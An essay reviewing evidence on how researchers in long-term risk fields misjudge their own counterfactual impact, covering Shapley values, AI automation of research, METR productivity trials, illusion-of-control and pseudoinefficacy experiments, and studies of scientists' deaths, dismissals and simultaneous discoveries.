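Counterfactual estimates can mislead people who add them together, even when each estimate is accurate. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives an example in which Alice and Bob each donate $1,000 to a project that needs $2,000 and is worth 15 units. The project would fail if either donation were missing, so each of them has a counterfactual impact of 15. Their impacts add up to 30, although the project is worth only 15.

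The credits can also add up to too little. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, so the world would still have had it if either one had never lived. Under the counterfactual measure, neither gets any credit for it.

Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, avoid both results. A person's Shapley value is the average of what they would add on joining a project, taken over every order in which people could have joined. Alice adds nothing if she joins first and 15 if she joins second, so her Shapley value is 7.5, and so is Bob's. Newton and Leibniz each get half the credit. Shapley values always sum to the total value produced, and two people who contribute the same thing get the same credit.

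This helps correct one kind of felt efficacy. Suppose that a risk assessment leads to a new safety rule, and that the rule needed a researcher, an adviser who read her report, a minister and an official who drafted the text. Each of the four can truthfully say that the rule wouldn't have happened without them, so a funder who gave each of them full credit would count four rules instead of one. Counterfactual credit can also excuse people too easily. In another of Sempere's examples, ten people release copies of the same harmful AI model, and the first copy does all the damage. Each can say that the other nine would have done it anyway, but Shapley values give each of them a tenth of the blame.

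Whether Shapley values should also guide choices is less clear. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls them "indisputably correct" for situations where people cooperate, and Sempere thinks people would achieve more by maximising them. Suppose Alice and Bob could each have funded a separate project worth 10. If both maximise their Shapley values, they switch, because 10 is more than 7.5, and the total rises from 15 to 20. But if only Alice switches, Bob's $1,000 can't fund the joint project alone, and the total falls to 10. So Alice should stay as long as Bob does. They could solve this by talking to each other, but then ordinary counterfactual reasoning about their joint options would also lead them to 20.

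Hiring shows the difference more clearly. If three equally good people apply for a post worth 100 units and would otherwise be idle, each has a counterfactual impact of 0 and a Shapley value of 8.33, while the organisation gets 75. Suppose one of the applicants could do something else worth 5. She should do it, because the organisation will fill the post anyway. If she used the comparison that helped Alice, she would remain an applicant, since 8.33 is more than 5. Shapley values are better for dividing credit afterwards, or for a group that plans together, than for one person who has to take other people's choices as given.

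### Planning for the worlds where it works

Many people who work on long-term risk simplify their calculations by setting some possibilities aside. A researcher might reason that if governments will never accept inspections, nothing she does will matter, so she may as well assume they will accept them.

To compare project A with project B, a researcher can take each way the world might be, multiply its probability by the difference between what A and B would achieve in it, and add up the results. The total is A's expected advantage over B. A world where A and B would do equally well adds nothing to the total, so she can ignore it when choosing between them, even if she believes it is the most likely one.

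The reasoning fails when the worlds she ignores would have changed her choice. Suppose a problem has a 20% chance of being easy, in which case project A would cut the risk by 1 in a million and project B would do nothing. It has an 80% chance of being hard, in which case B would cut the risk by 0.5 in a million and A would do nothing. The expected reduction is 0.4 in a million for B and 0.2 in a million for A. But a researcher who considers only the easy world, perhaps because she can picture herself succeeding there, picks A. A smaller error could also lead her to pick A, because A becomes the better choice once the easy world is more than one-third likely. Overestimating that probability as 35% instead of 20% is enough.

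A world can also look hopeless only because she hasn't considered all her options. If governments refuse inspections, her research on inspections is wasted, but a stockpile of protective equipment might still save many people. She can ignore that world when choosing between two inspection projects, but not when deciding whether to work on inspections at all.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who is very pessimistic about AI risk, warned in *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy* (2022) against acting as if a clever scheme will work on the grounds that everyone dies if it doesn't. He argues that a person who bases her plans on something she has reason to think false is planning for a more comfortable world than the real one. Each further assumption makes that world less likely. If she makes three convenient assumptions, each with an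 independent 30% chance of being true, there is only a 2.7% chance that all three are true.

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), Jeffrey Ladish preferred a comparison with card games, where a losing player works out which draws could still save her and plays so as to win if one of them comes. This is the sound version of the reasoning, because the player can act as if the card will come without thinking it likely. She would still be foolish to bet her savings on it. Researchers may find it harder to separate acting on an assumption from believing it, because they spend years working under the assumption and have to persuade funders and colleagues to share it.

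### Is anyone that important?

The largest estimates of what one researcher can do depend on counting future generations. If eight billion people are at stake, cutting the risk by 2.2 in a million saves about 17,000 lives in expectation. If a quadrillion future people are also at stake, it saves about two billion. Claiming a tiny reduction in risk can therefore mean claiming enormous influence, which some philosophers think requires unusually strong evidence.

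MacAskill, who came up with the example of Sophie and her replaceable charity job, makes a version of this argument in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020). He asks whether people alive now can do more good with their resources than people at any other time. If humanity lasts a long time, very many people will live, and it would be surprising if those alive today were the most influential. He also argues that people have become better placed to influence the future as their knowledge has grown, which suggests that later generations will be better placed still.

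The result depends heavily on the starting probability, as an invented case shows. If humanity lasts a million centuries and each is equally likely to be the most influential, the chance that it is this one is one in a million. Evidence that is a thousand times more likely if this century is the most influential than if it isn't would raise that chance only to about one in a thousand. Toby Ord, replying to an earlier version of MacAskill's argument, objected that early periods should get higher starting probabilities than later ones. Suppose a century's probability is inversely proportional to its position in the sequence, and this is the 2,000th. The starting chance is then about one in 29,000, and the same evidence raises it to about one in 30.

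In *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2023), Andreas Mogensen replies that MacAskill's definition of influence is importantly ambiguous, and he criticises both arguments. A researcher can choose between two long-term risks without settling this dispute, because if this century is special, wastewater testing and weapons inspection both become more valuable by about the same factor. The dispute matters far more when she compares either of them with malaria nets, which mostly help people alive now.

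The economist Robin Hanson suggested a stricter test, which Yudkowsky discusses as the "leverage penalty" in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). Very few people can be in a position to decide what happens to N others, so the initial probability that any one person is in that position should be about one in N. This probability falls as fast as the stakes rise, so someone who thinks she could save a trillion people should expect, before looking at any evidence, to save about one.

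The penalty stops people from multiplying their importance by imagining a larger future. But it can go too far, as in Yudkowsky's essay, whose title character keeps refusing to believe in an extraordinary opportunity even after seeing evidence that ought to convince anyone. Ordinary evidence often overcomes long odds, as when someone checks a lottery ticket against the winning numbers. The screens in front of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 not to report an apparent American missile attack, gave him good evidence that his position was unusual. Most researchers have only an argument that their problem is important and a feeling that they are good at it. The feeling is weak evidence, because many people who never influenced anything have had it too.

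### When the stand-in is a machine

All these estimates depend on who would otherwise do the work. That increasingly includes AI systems, which now do much of the coding and a growing share of the research at leading AI companies. 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 10,000 people do frontier AI research. It argues that AI systems able to do a mid-level engineer's work could effectively expand that workforce more than a hundredfold using existing computing power.

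The logarithmic example shows how this could change one person's effect. Suppose that 99,000 automated researchers join the 1,000 human ones, each as good as a person and needing no help. The field's total cut in risk doubles, from 1 percentage point to 2, but the next human cuts the risk by only about 0.02 in a million, a hundredth of what she would have achieved before automation. Suppose instead that the automated researchers are useful only under supervision, and that each human can direct 99 of them. The next human then makes another 99 automated researchers useful, and together they cut the risk by 2.2 in a million, the same as she would have achieved alone before automation.

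So far, automation's effect on how replaceable a researcher is seems to depend on seniority. MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It concluded that safety organisations lack senior researchers who can supervise others, and that automation makes this worse by raising the standard for human contributions. Automation has made newcomers who run experiments designed by others easier to replace, but it may make people who can judge which experiments are worth running harder to replace. These are the views of people who hire, not measurements of what any researcher adds.

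Automation also shortens the delay in a speed-up estimate. If the next group of human researchers would have taken two years to reach the same result, but an AI system will reach it in four months, the researcher who gets there first brings the result forward by four months instead of two years. Her work is worth a sixth as much, unless the danger is likely to come within those four months or her result is needed to make the AI systems safe. She may not notice this drop in value, because the same tools let her finish more projects.

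For the biologist, the effect may differ between parts of a single project. AI systems could soon take over much of the analysis of her wastewater data, the part she is proudest of, but someone still has to persuade a city to let her take the samples.

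## Experiments on felt efficacy and judgement

A researcher who finishes more projects with AI tools may well feel more effective, but she can't easily check whether she is. Experimenters can check such feelings in settings where they control or measure the real effect. The participants in these experiments were mostly programmers, students, donors and paid online workers, so applying the results to people who work on long-term risk requires some further argument.

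### Feeling faster

The closest test on technical workers is a trial that Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran in the first half of 2025 at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and a simulated coin toss decided for each task whether they could use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* compares how much time people thought AI saved with how much it did save.

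| | Effect of allowing AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The programmers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it, so they weren't bad judges of their work in general. They had also recorded the times that contradicted their overall impression themselves. But nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so a programmer who took two hours with it couldn't see that he might have needed only 100 minutes without it. A researcher who asks what her own work added faces the same difficulty.

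Screen recordings may help explain why the programmers felt faster. With AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. Some said the work took less effort, and they may have mistaken less effort for less time.

METR's second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, did not find the slowdown again. It had 57 programmers, 10 of them from the first trial. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time those 10 took by 18% and the time the new recruits took by 4%, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. The programmers who were surest that AI helped them were the hardest to test. Some refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason.

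In the spring of 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. They typically said that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question. These answers can differ because people use AI for things that weren't worth doing before. A researcher might build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of a week and feel very productive, although the project hardly needed one.

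METR has reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of ten times or more. METR could check the public output of two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR weakly favours the explanation that this knowledge made them more accurate, though they may have overcorrected or do different work. If METR is right, people can partly correct for overestimating their gains once they know about the tendency. The sample was far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

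People can also underestimate a gain. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which freelance programmers did one short, self-contained task. Those with an AI assistant finished 56% faster but estimated their gain at about 35%. But overestimates seem to be more common. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, finds that studies report gains more consistently when programmers say how productive they feel than when researchers measure output.

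The 2025 trial had only 16 participants, and they judged a tool rather than their own importance. But they were well placed to judge it, because each task took about two hours and they knew when it was finished and how long it had taken. A researcher who wonders whether her report made a pandemic less likely has no comparable information, so there is little reason to expect her to judge more accurately.

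### Credit for what would have happened anyway

Psychologists have long studied people's beliefs about their own influence, often with lotteries. In 1975, Ellen Langer let some people choose a lottery ticket and gave others one at random. *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024) reports that the choosers wanted $8.67 to sell their ticket back and the others only $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. Langer called this the illusion of control.

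Many later experiments seemed to support this. *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control* (2013), a meta-analysis, reports an average effect of 0.62, which is moderate to large. It also warns that the experiments measured such different things that they may not all concern the same phenomenon.

Later experiments have challenged the theory's claim about choice. People who pick a ticket may want more money for it because they like it, or because they would hate to see it win after selling it. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2020), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, tried to separate these motives from a belief in better odds. In their 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants, choosing rarely made people feel more likely to win. In one experiment, people could bet up to 50 cents on a number. When all the numbers were equally good,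 choosers and non-choosers both bet about 18 cents. When some numbers were better, choosers bet 25 cents and non-choosers 20, so the measure could detect a sense of control when people had good reason for one.

In a few of the experiments, people who chose gave themselves better odds. When one of three boxes held a prize, those who chose a box put their chance of winning at 35.6% on average, against 32.1% for those who got one at random. Klusowski and colleagues trace this to a minority who already believed that one box was luckier and picked it when they could, so choosing revealed their illusion without causing it. Monson and colleagues repeated the last experiment with 3,064 people. About 21% gave the boxes unequal odds before anyone had a box, and 22% did so afterwards, whether or not they had chosen their own.

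This suggests that picking a project doesn't in itself make researchers overrate it, though they will tend to pick projects they already overrate. Suppose the biologist compares five equally promising problems, and her estimate of each is off by a random error of the same typical size. The one that looks best will, on average, look 1.16 standard deviations better than it is. A field can therefore be full of people who overestimate what they can do about their own problem, even if none of them is vain.

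Another group of experiments is closer to the question of whether one's work had an effect. Participants play a doctor who sees 40 or 50 invented patients, decides whether to give each of them a drug, and learns who recovers. The correct measure of the drug's effect is

Δp = P(recovery with the drug) − P(recovery without it)

In *Illusions of causality*, Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015) review two decades of their own experiments and related work. Participants often believe that a drug works even when 80% of patients recover with or without it. This illusion is stronger when the good outcome is common, for example when 75% of patients recover instead of 25%, and when the supposed cause is common, as when a participant gives the drug to nearly everyone.

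Both conditions hold for long-term risk. The good outcome, no catastrophe, occurs almost every year, and researchers work every year. They also can't calculate Δp, because the second term requires years without the field, and there are none. Few would claim credit for another year without a pandemic, since they know such years are common anyway. They are more likely to make the mistake over smaller successes. If the biologist briefs ten cities on wastewater testing and eight adopt it, she will probably feel persuasive, although eight might have adopted it without her. She could check by looking at the adoption rate in cities she never briefed.

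Training may only partly reduce the causal illusion. Matute and colleagues think scientific thinking is the best protection, but note that scientists also have superstitions and quick intuitions that mislead them. *Reducing the causal illusion* describes the illusion as hard to remove, especially when the expected effect occurs often.

Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, found that people with a great deal of control underestimate it. They suggest that people estimate their control imperfectly, and that someone with almost none can hardly guess too low, while someone with almost complete control can hardly guess too high. If so, most risk researchers would overestimate their effect, because it is usually tiny, while the few people who could stop a dangerous experiment with one phone call might underestimate theirs. According to Many Co-Authors,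 a project that records who handled the data in Gino's joint papers, Gino handled all the data for this one. Moore and others have since directly replicated one of its three studies, with largely the same result. Researchers' tendency to overestimate their share of joint papers also fits the pattern.

In a 1979 experiment, depressed students were better than others at noticing that pressing a button had no effect on a light. This led to the well-known idea that depressed people judge their control more accurately. Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, ran a similar task with 246 online workers and 134 students, and found no sign that people with more depressive symptoms were more accurate or less overconfident. If anything, the more depressed online workers overestimated their control more, according to SciTechDaily, though anxiety may have been the real cause. These results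 give no reason to treat a researcher's despair about her impact as better evidence than a colleague's enthusiasm.

### The people who can't be helped

People can also feel less effective while achieving just as much. In a 1990s experiment, people were less willing to send clean water to a refugee camp of 250,000 people than to one of 11,000, although the water could save 4,500 lives in either camp. That was 41% of the smaller camp but less than 2% of the larger one. The size of the camp would cancel out in the 80,000 Hours framework, but people's feelings seem to depend only on the share saved.

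In *Pseudoinefficacy*, Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga (2015) use the term to mean being less willing to give effective help because one knows of others who cannot be helped. They gave each of 94 Swedish students seven ten-kronor coins and a letter from a children's charity. Some students read about one hungry child who would receive whatever they gave. Others read about two children, only one of whom would receive the money. The first group gave 26.5 kronor on average, compared with 20.2 in the second, and felt better about giving.

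The students rated how likely their gift was to make a real difference on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings averaged 2.4 for one child and 2.1 for two, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Västfjäll and colleagues therefore explain the result mainly by mood, arguing that sadness about the child who gets nothing spoils the pleasure of helping the other. This study alone can't establish that, because the difference in perceived effect was about 0.4 standard deviations, not much smaller than the 0.5 for mood. With so few students, both could easily have played a part.

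The students presented with two children also didn't know which one they would help, and people tend to dislike uncertainty. A later study removed this uncertainty by naming the child who would be helped. In that study, 543 Americans rated, from 0 to 100, the "warm glow" they would feel if they donated.

| Children helped | Children who can't be helped | Average warm glow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 54.9 |
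| 1 | 1 | 50.8 |
| 1 | 6 | 47.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 55.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 60.4 |

The glow from helping one child fell as the number of children left out rose, but only by about a quarter of a standard deviation in total. The glow from helping two children was higher when a third child was left out. That increase could be due to chance, and the glow fell instead when the same people rated every version, but the result shows how noisy the measure is.

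Two smaller experiments give better evidence that mood matters. Västfjäll and colleagues put six pictures beside the child whom participants could help. Unpleasant pictures unrelated to children, such as one of a shark, reduced the warm glow compared with showing the child alone, but plain shapes did not. A shark gives no information about what a donation achieves, so those participants can't have been reacting to a calculation. However, both experiments measured expected feelings, not whether anyone gave less.

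Something similar could happen to people who spend their days reading about disasters. If the biologist learns of a secret weapons programme that she can do nothing about, her wastewater work may start to feel pointless, even though it protects as many people as before. The small share of the problem that she solves is also discouraging. Her work can save thousands of lives in expectation and still remove a far smaller share of the danger than the share of people in the larger camp that the water could save.

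Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga report in *Whoever Saves One Life Saves the World* that some people help less when they think of those out of reach, while others feel bad and become more determined to help. People who choose to work on long-term risk may well belong mostly to the second group, since the problem would have put off many of the others before they started. *Pseudoinefficacy in voluntary resource allocation*, Västfjäll's final report on a project with more than 30 experiments, says that three things reduce the demotivating effect: knowing that the feelings are irrelevant, thinking about what is morally right, and reasoning analytically. Researchers who calculate their expected impact already reason analytically. The project mostly studied individuals who gave money, and it left open whether people who give their time, or organisations that allocate help, behave the same way.

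### Fear without a remedy

Some psychologists expect a stronger reaction than discouragement. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, which describes how people respond to frightening messages. In this model, people first judge how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial, they ignore it. If it frightens them, they consider whether a response would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). They try to reduce the danger when both are high, but when either is low they try to reduce their fear instead, for example by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or resenting whoever warned them.

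The model predicts that frightening people should help only if they also believe in a remedy. Witte and Mike Allen reviewed about a hundred studies in 2000 and found that strong warnings changed behaviour most when they came with a convincing remedy, and produced the most defensiveness when they came without one. Peters, Ruiter and Kok used stricter criteria in *Threatening communication* (2013). They counted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured what people did, and they found six. In those, a greater threat changed behaviour by 0.31 standard deviations, but only when efficacy was high. Greater efficacy changed it by 0.71 standard deviations, but only when the threat was high.

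The prediction that fear without efficacy backfires has less support. In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) pooled 248 samples with 27,372 people. Frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour an average of 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction, and more when they included information about efficacy. The researchers found no circumstances in which such messages backfired. So hopelessness probably weakens the effect of a warning more often than it reverses it.

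Most of these studies concern health advice such as getting a vaccination or giving up smoking, where experts already know what works, whereas a risk researcher often has to invent the remedy. She can also avoid a frightening problem by moving to an easier one in the same field. The biologist's choice of wastewater over weapons inspection might be avoidance of this kind, but Medawar would have advised the same choice for good reasons. What she says about inspection afterwards is better evidence of her motive than the choice itself. She is following his advice if she still thinks that inspection matters more but that she can't do it, but she may be managing her fear if she gradually decides that biological weapons were never much of a danger.

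### Disliking the remedy

People's beliefs about a remedy can affect even how large they judge the problem to be, which ought to be the part of a ranking least exposed to felt efficacy. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, gave Americans a statement that global temperatures would rise by a certain amount this century, together with a proposed solution. Among Republicans, 22% accepted that temperatures would rise at least that much when the solution was government regulation, compared with 55% when it was free-market technology. Democrats' answers hardly depended on the solution. In another experiment, supporters of gun control played down the threat of violent break-ins when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

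These participants disliked a remedy for political reasons and didn't necessarily think it would fail. Solution aversion is therefore different from low response efficacy, though the two could affect a researcher similarly. Someone who opposes strict regulation may find reasons to think a risk is small if regulation is the only known way to reduce it. An engineer might do the same with a problem that diplomats would have to solve, because her skills wouldn't help. Campbell and Kay didn't test the engineer's case, and it may be different because people are often more loyal to their politics than to a method.

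Experts know more about their subject than someone who has just read a short statement about it, so one paragraph about a solution should sway them less. But they are also better at finding objections to conclusions they dislike. A researcher could test herself by imagining a cheap remedy that suited her skills and politics, and asking whether the danger would then seem larger. If it would, her estimate of the danger depends partly on the remedy.

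### Does confidence improve the work?

Even an inaccurate belief might be worth having if it makes people work better. Bandura argued that self-efficacy, the belief that one can do something, has this effect because it leads people to set harder goals, try harder and keep going after failures. Hundreds of studies have found that confident people perform better, though this could partly be because good performers have more reason to be confident.

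The psychologist Jeffrey Vancouver and his colleagues tested the causal claim with Mastermind, a game in which players deduce a hidden code from feedback on their guesses. In *Two Studies Examining the Negative Effect of Self-Efficacy on Performance* (2002), they raised the self-efficacy of 43 of 87 students, who then did worse in the next game. In the second study, 104 students reported their self-efficacy before each game. When it was higher, they were more likely to be overconfident about how well they had used the feedback, and they made more logical errors. Vancouver attributes this to people seeing less need for effort when they feel close to a goal.

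Bandura and Edwin Locke replied in *Negative Self-Efficacy and Goal Effects Revisited* (2003). They cited nine meta-analyses that found positive effects of self-efficacy across many kinds of work, and argued that these contradicted the claim that believing in oneself does harm. They added that some doubt can be useful while preparing for a task, because it gives people a reason to learn, but that people need confidence once they start.

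The two sides were partly measuring different things. Better players are usually more confident, so confidence and performance go together when researchers compare people. But the same player can still do worse in the games where she feels most confident. In *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Within-Person Self-Efficacy Domain*, Sitzmann and Yeo (2013) pooled studies that followed the same people over time. Past performance raised self-efficacy considerably, but self-efficacy had almost no effect on later performance once they allowed for people's general improvement. Raising someone's confidence therefore seems a weak way to improve their work on average, though it helps in some cases and hurts in others.

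The students playing Mastermind also couldn't choose whether to start, which is the decision that matters most in choosing a research problem. Vancouver, More and Yoder (2008), in *Self-Efficacy and Resource Allocation*, found support for a model that includes this decision. People who think they have too little chance of succeeding put in no effort. Just above that point they put in a lot, and as their confidence rises further, they put in less. On this model, the biologist needs enough confidence to think working on weapons inspection is worth a try. If she becomes much surer than that, she may stop looking for ways a state could cheat her inspectors.

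## Career and publication records

Researchers normally can't see what their field would be like without them. But when scientists die suddenly, governments dismiss professors, or borders open, economists can compare fields that lost or gained people with similar fields that didn't.

### When a star dies

Productive scientists choose to work with each other, so the success of a scientist's collaborators is weak evidence of how much she helped them. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, avoided this problem by studying sudden deaths. An unexpected death is unrelated to how productive the dead scientist's coauthors were about to be, so if their output changes afterwards, the loss is probably the cause. They identified 112 eminent American life scientists who died unexpectedly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. They followed 5,267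 of these stars' coauthors at medical schools and matched almost all of them to coauthors of living stars by age, publication record and history of collaboration.

After the deaths, the coauthors' output, weighted by how often scientists cite the journals they published in, fell by about 8% compared with their matches. Their output of papers written without the star fell by about 5%. Output did not recover on either measure. Since the average star had 47 coauthors, a 5% fall for each adds up to the work of two or three of them.

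Coauthors at the star's own institution did no worse than distant ones, and the star's links to grant-awarding panels made no clear difference. The estimated fall was about 17% for coauthors whose topics overlapped most with the star's and 6% for the others, though the difference is only just statistically significant. Azoulay and colleagues take these results as a sign that the stars had mainly supplied ideas.

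That study followed only the star's collaborators. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, also looked at everyone else in the field. They studied 452 stars who died while still active, 41% of them suddenly and most of the others after a long illness. For each paper a star had led in the last five years of life, they used an algorithm to collect the most similar papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and treated these as a subfield. This produced 3,076 subfields, averaging about 76 papers each by the time of the star's death. They compared these with 31,142 subfields built the same way around papers that living stars of similar age had published in the same journals and years.

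| Papers in the subfield, leaving out the star's own | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| By the star's collaborators | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| By everyone else, and among the most-cited 1% of papers | +38% |
| All papers | +5.2%, not clearly different from zero |

Collaborators had written only about a tenth of the papers, so a modest rise in everyone else's output made up for the decline in theirs within five years. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere.

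The stars hadn't kept these outsiders away by controlling money or journals. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars sat on a panel that awarded federal grants, and only three edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders didn't want to challenge a leading figure. In support of this, outsiders published about 13% more papers after the death of a star with above-median citations, but only 4% more after the death of one with fewer. But fame can't be the whole explanation, because in an appendix they report a rise of only about 3% for the most elite group, which includes members of the national academies, and this rise could be due to chance.

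The study shows that a star can easily misjudge her own effect, because she sees the collaborators she helps but never meets the outsiders who would have entered the field without her. It doesn't show that fields are better off when their stars die. It leaves out the papers the star would have written, and the newcomers published no more in total than before, because they moved their effort from other subfields. In a field of 30 people working on a neglected risk, there may be no outsiders waiting to enter, and the star's absence could leave a gap unfilled. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure.

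### Dismissals and arrivals

In 1933 the new Nazi government began to dismiss Jewish and politically unwelcome professors from German universities. Some departments lost many people and others lost nobody, for reasons that had little to do with how their research was going. In *Peer Effects in Science*, Fabian Waldinger (2012) followed every physicist, chemist and mathematician at German universities from 1925 to 1938. He compared scientists who stayed in departments that lost colleagues with scientists in the same subject whose departments lost none. He found no effect on the output of those who stayed, even when the lost colleagues were excellent. An earlier version of the paper did find that scientists who lost a coauthor of average quality published less, by about an eighth in physics and a sixth in chemistry.

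Students suffered more than colleagues did. In *Quality Matters* (2010), Waldinger studied mathematics PhD students and estimated that raising the quality of a department's professors by one standard deviation increased a student's chance of becoming a full professor by 10 percentage points. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compares the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists cut a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 for losing 10% of its buildings. Departments recovered from the bombing, but the damage from the dismissals lasted for decades, partly because the lost stars would have attracted other good scientists. A scientist who judges her effect by how much she helps her colleagues may therefore misjudge it, since more of it may come through students and later recruits, whose achievements she may not live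 to see.

Economists have also studied the arrival of new researchers. Soviet mathematicians had worked in partial isolation from the West for decades and were especially strong in some areas, such as partial differential equations. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 emigrated, and 336 settled in the United States. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, George Borjas and Kirk Doran (2012) compared Americans working in the areas where the Soviets were strong with those working in other areas. After 1992, the first group published less than the comparison would predict. They were also more likely to move to a lower-ranked institution or stop publishing, and less likely to write a very highly cited paper. The newcomers' papers roughly filled the gap, but Borjas and Doran found no sign that American mathematics as a whole grew much,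 probably because universities and journals didn't add many posts or pages for the new arrivals.

The opposite happened in chemistry. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, compared the fields of chemists who fled to the United States with the fields of other German chemists. Patents by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields, mainly because the émigrés attracted new people. A talented newcomer may therefore displace people or attract them, probably depending largely on whether the field has room to grow. A researcher who joins a risk field with a fixed number of posts is likely to displace others, as the mathematicians did, but is more likely to attract them, as the chemists did, if funders have more money than good applicants.

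### Was anyone else close?

These studies measure flows of papers or patents, and most of the papers would have mattered little either way. For a single important discovery, the usual evidence is whether someone else also made it. The sociologist Robert Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber examined 264 discoveries that two or more scientists had made independently. Merton reports in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and two had nine. He suspected that many discoveries with one known discoverer would have had more if other scientists hadn't stopped working on them when they saw the result in print.

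Merton and Barber set out to collect shared discoveries, so their list can't show what proportion of all discoveries are shared. Merton also didn't conclude that great scientists are unimportant. The physicist Lord Kelvin acknowledged that others had also made at least 32 of his discoveries, so none of these depended on him alone, but it took about thirty other scientists to make them all.

Wentworth (2024), in *Leading The Parade*, applies a similar idea to researchers who want to do good. If the person who seems to be leading a parade turned down a side street, the others would soon carry on without him. Wentworth thinks most famous scientists led only in this sense, in that they were first but had little counterfactual impact. To judge a discoverer's impact, he asks whether anyone else was close to the same discovery. It counts against the discoverer if someone else found the same thing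 at about the same time, or if the discovery came soon after a new instrument or new data made it possible.

Newton's calculus fails this test because Leibniz developed calculus independently. Wentworth's example of a discovery that passes is information theory, Claude Shannon's mathematical account of how much information a channel can carry. Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley had laid its foundations about 20 years earlier, and no important new tool or data had appeared since. As far as Wentworth knows, nobody else had made much progress towards Shannon's main ideas, and he guesses that the world would have waited decades for them without Shannon. He treats the question as one of degree, and says he has never seen anyone estimate such delays systematically across many discoveries.

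One commenter on *Leading the Parade* doubts that more than about five people alive at the time could have come up with calculus, so two discoverers don't prove that many others were close behind. Suppose ten people could make a discovery, each with a 20% chance of doing so within a decade. The chance that exactly two succeed is 30%. If only three people could make it, each with a 50% chance, the chance that exactly two succeed is 38%. Two discoverers are therefore weak evidence of whether the group was large or small. But if one of the ten works on something else, the chance that anyone makes the discovery that decade falls only from 89% to 87%, whereas if one of the three does, it falls from 88% to 75%. Calculus would still have been discovered without Newton, since Leibniz also succeeded, but the size of the group matters to a researcher choosing a problem that nobody has solved yet.

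The same commenter thinks Alan Turing was close to discovering information theory, because he had measured evidence on a logarithmic scale. Another replies that this was only a small part of Shannon's work. Someone else points out that scientists talk about unfinished ideas, so a discoverer who seems independent may have got a start from the first discoverer. That would make the first discoverer more important than the test suggests.

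The first person to solve a problem can also determine which solution everyone adopts. One commenter gives the example of leaded petrol. Several substances would have stopped engines from knocking, and choosing one without lead could have prevented a great deal of brain damage. Somebody would have found an additive anyway, but who found one first may have determined which one the industry used. A researcher who helps write the first safety standard for a new technology could have a similar effect, even if someone else would have written a standard a year later. Wentworth agrees that this could be a way to have a lot of counterfactual impact, and asks for examples of people who did it on purpose.

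Another commenter says he published a paper that he thought only someone with his unusual perspective could have written. Within two years, someone else had independently produced the same idea and even the same figures. Feeling irreplaceable can be misleading, so a researcher who wants to know whether someone else would do her work will probably learn more by reading other people's unfinished work than by considering how original her own seems.

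### Luck and a steady factor

A researcher may also judge her ability from her best result. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years and counted each paper's citations in its first ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be any paper in the sequence, from first to last. It usually appeared in the first 20 years of a career, but only because physicists published most of their papers then. The papers just after it were cited no more than the ones before.

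To explain this, Sinatra and colleagues propose a simple model:

citations to a paper = Q × p

Here p is the potential of the project, which is a matter of luck and which every scientist draws from the same distribution. Q is a personal factor that measures how well a scientist turns projects into papers that others cite, and it hardly changes during a career. For 95% of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, the Q from the first half of their papers differed from the Q from the second half by no more than chance would predict. A physicist with a Q of 1.2 has to write about 100 papers to expect the best of them to get 30 citations. With a Q of 10, the best of 100 papers should get about 250.

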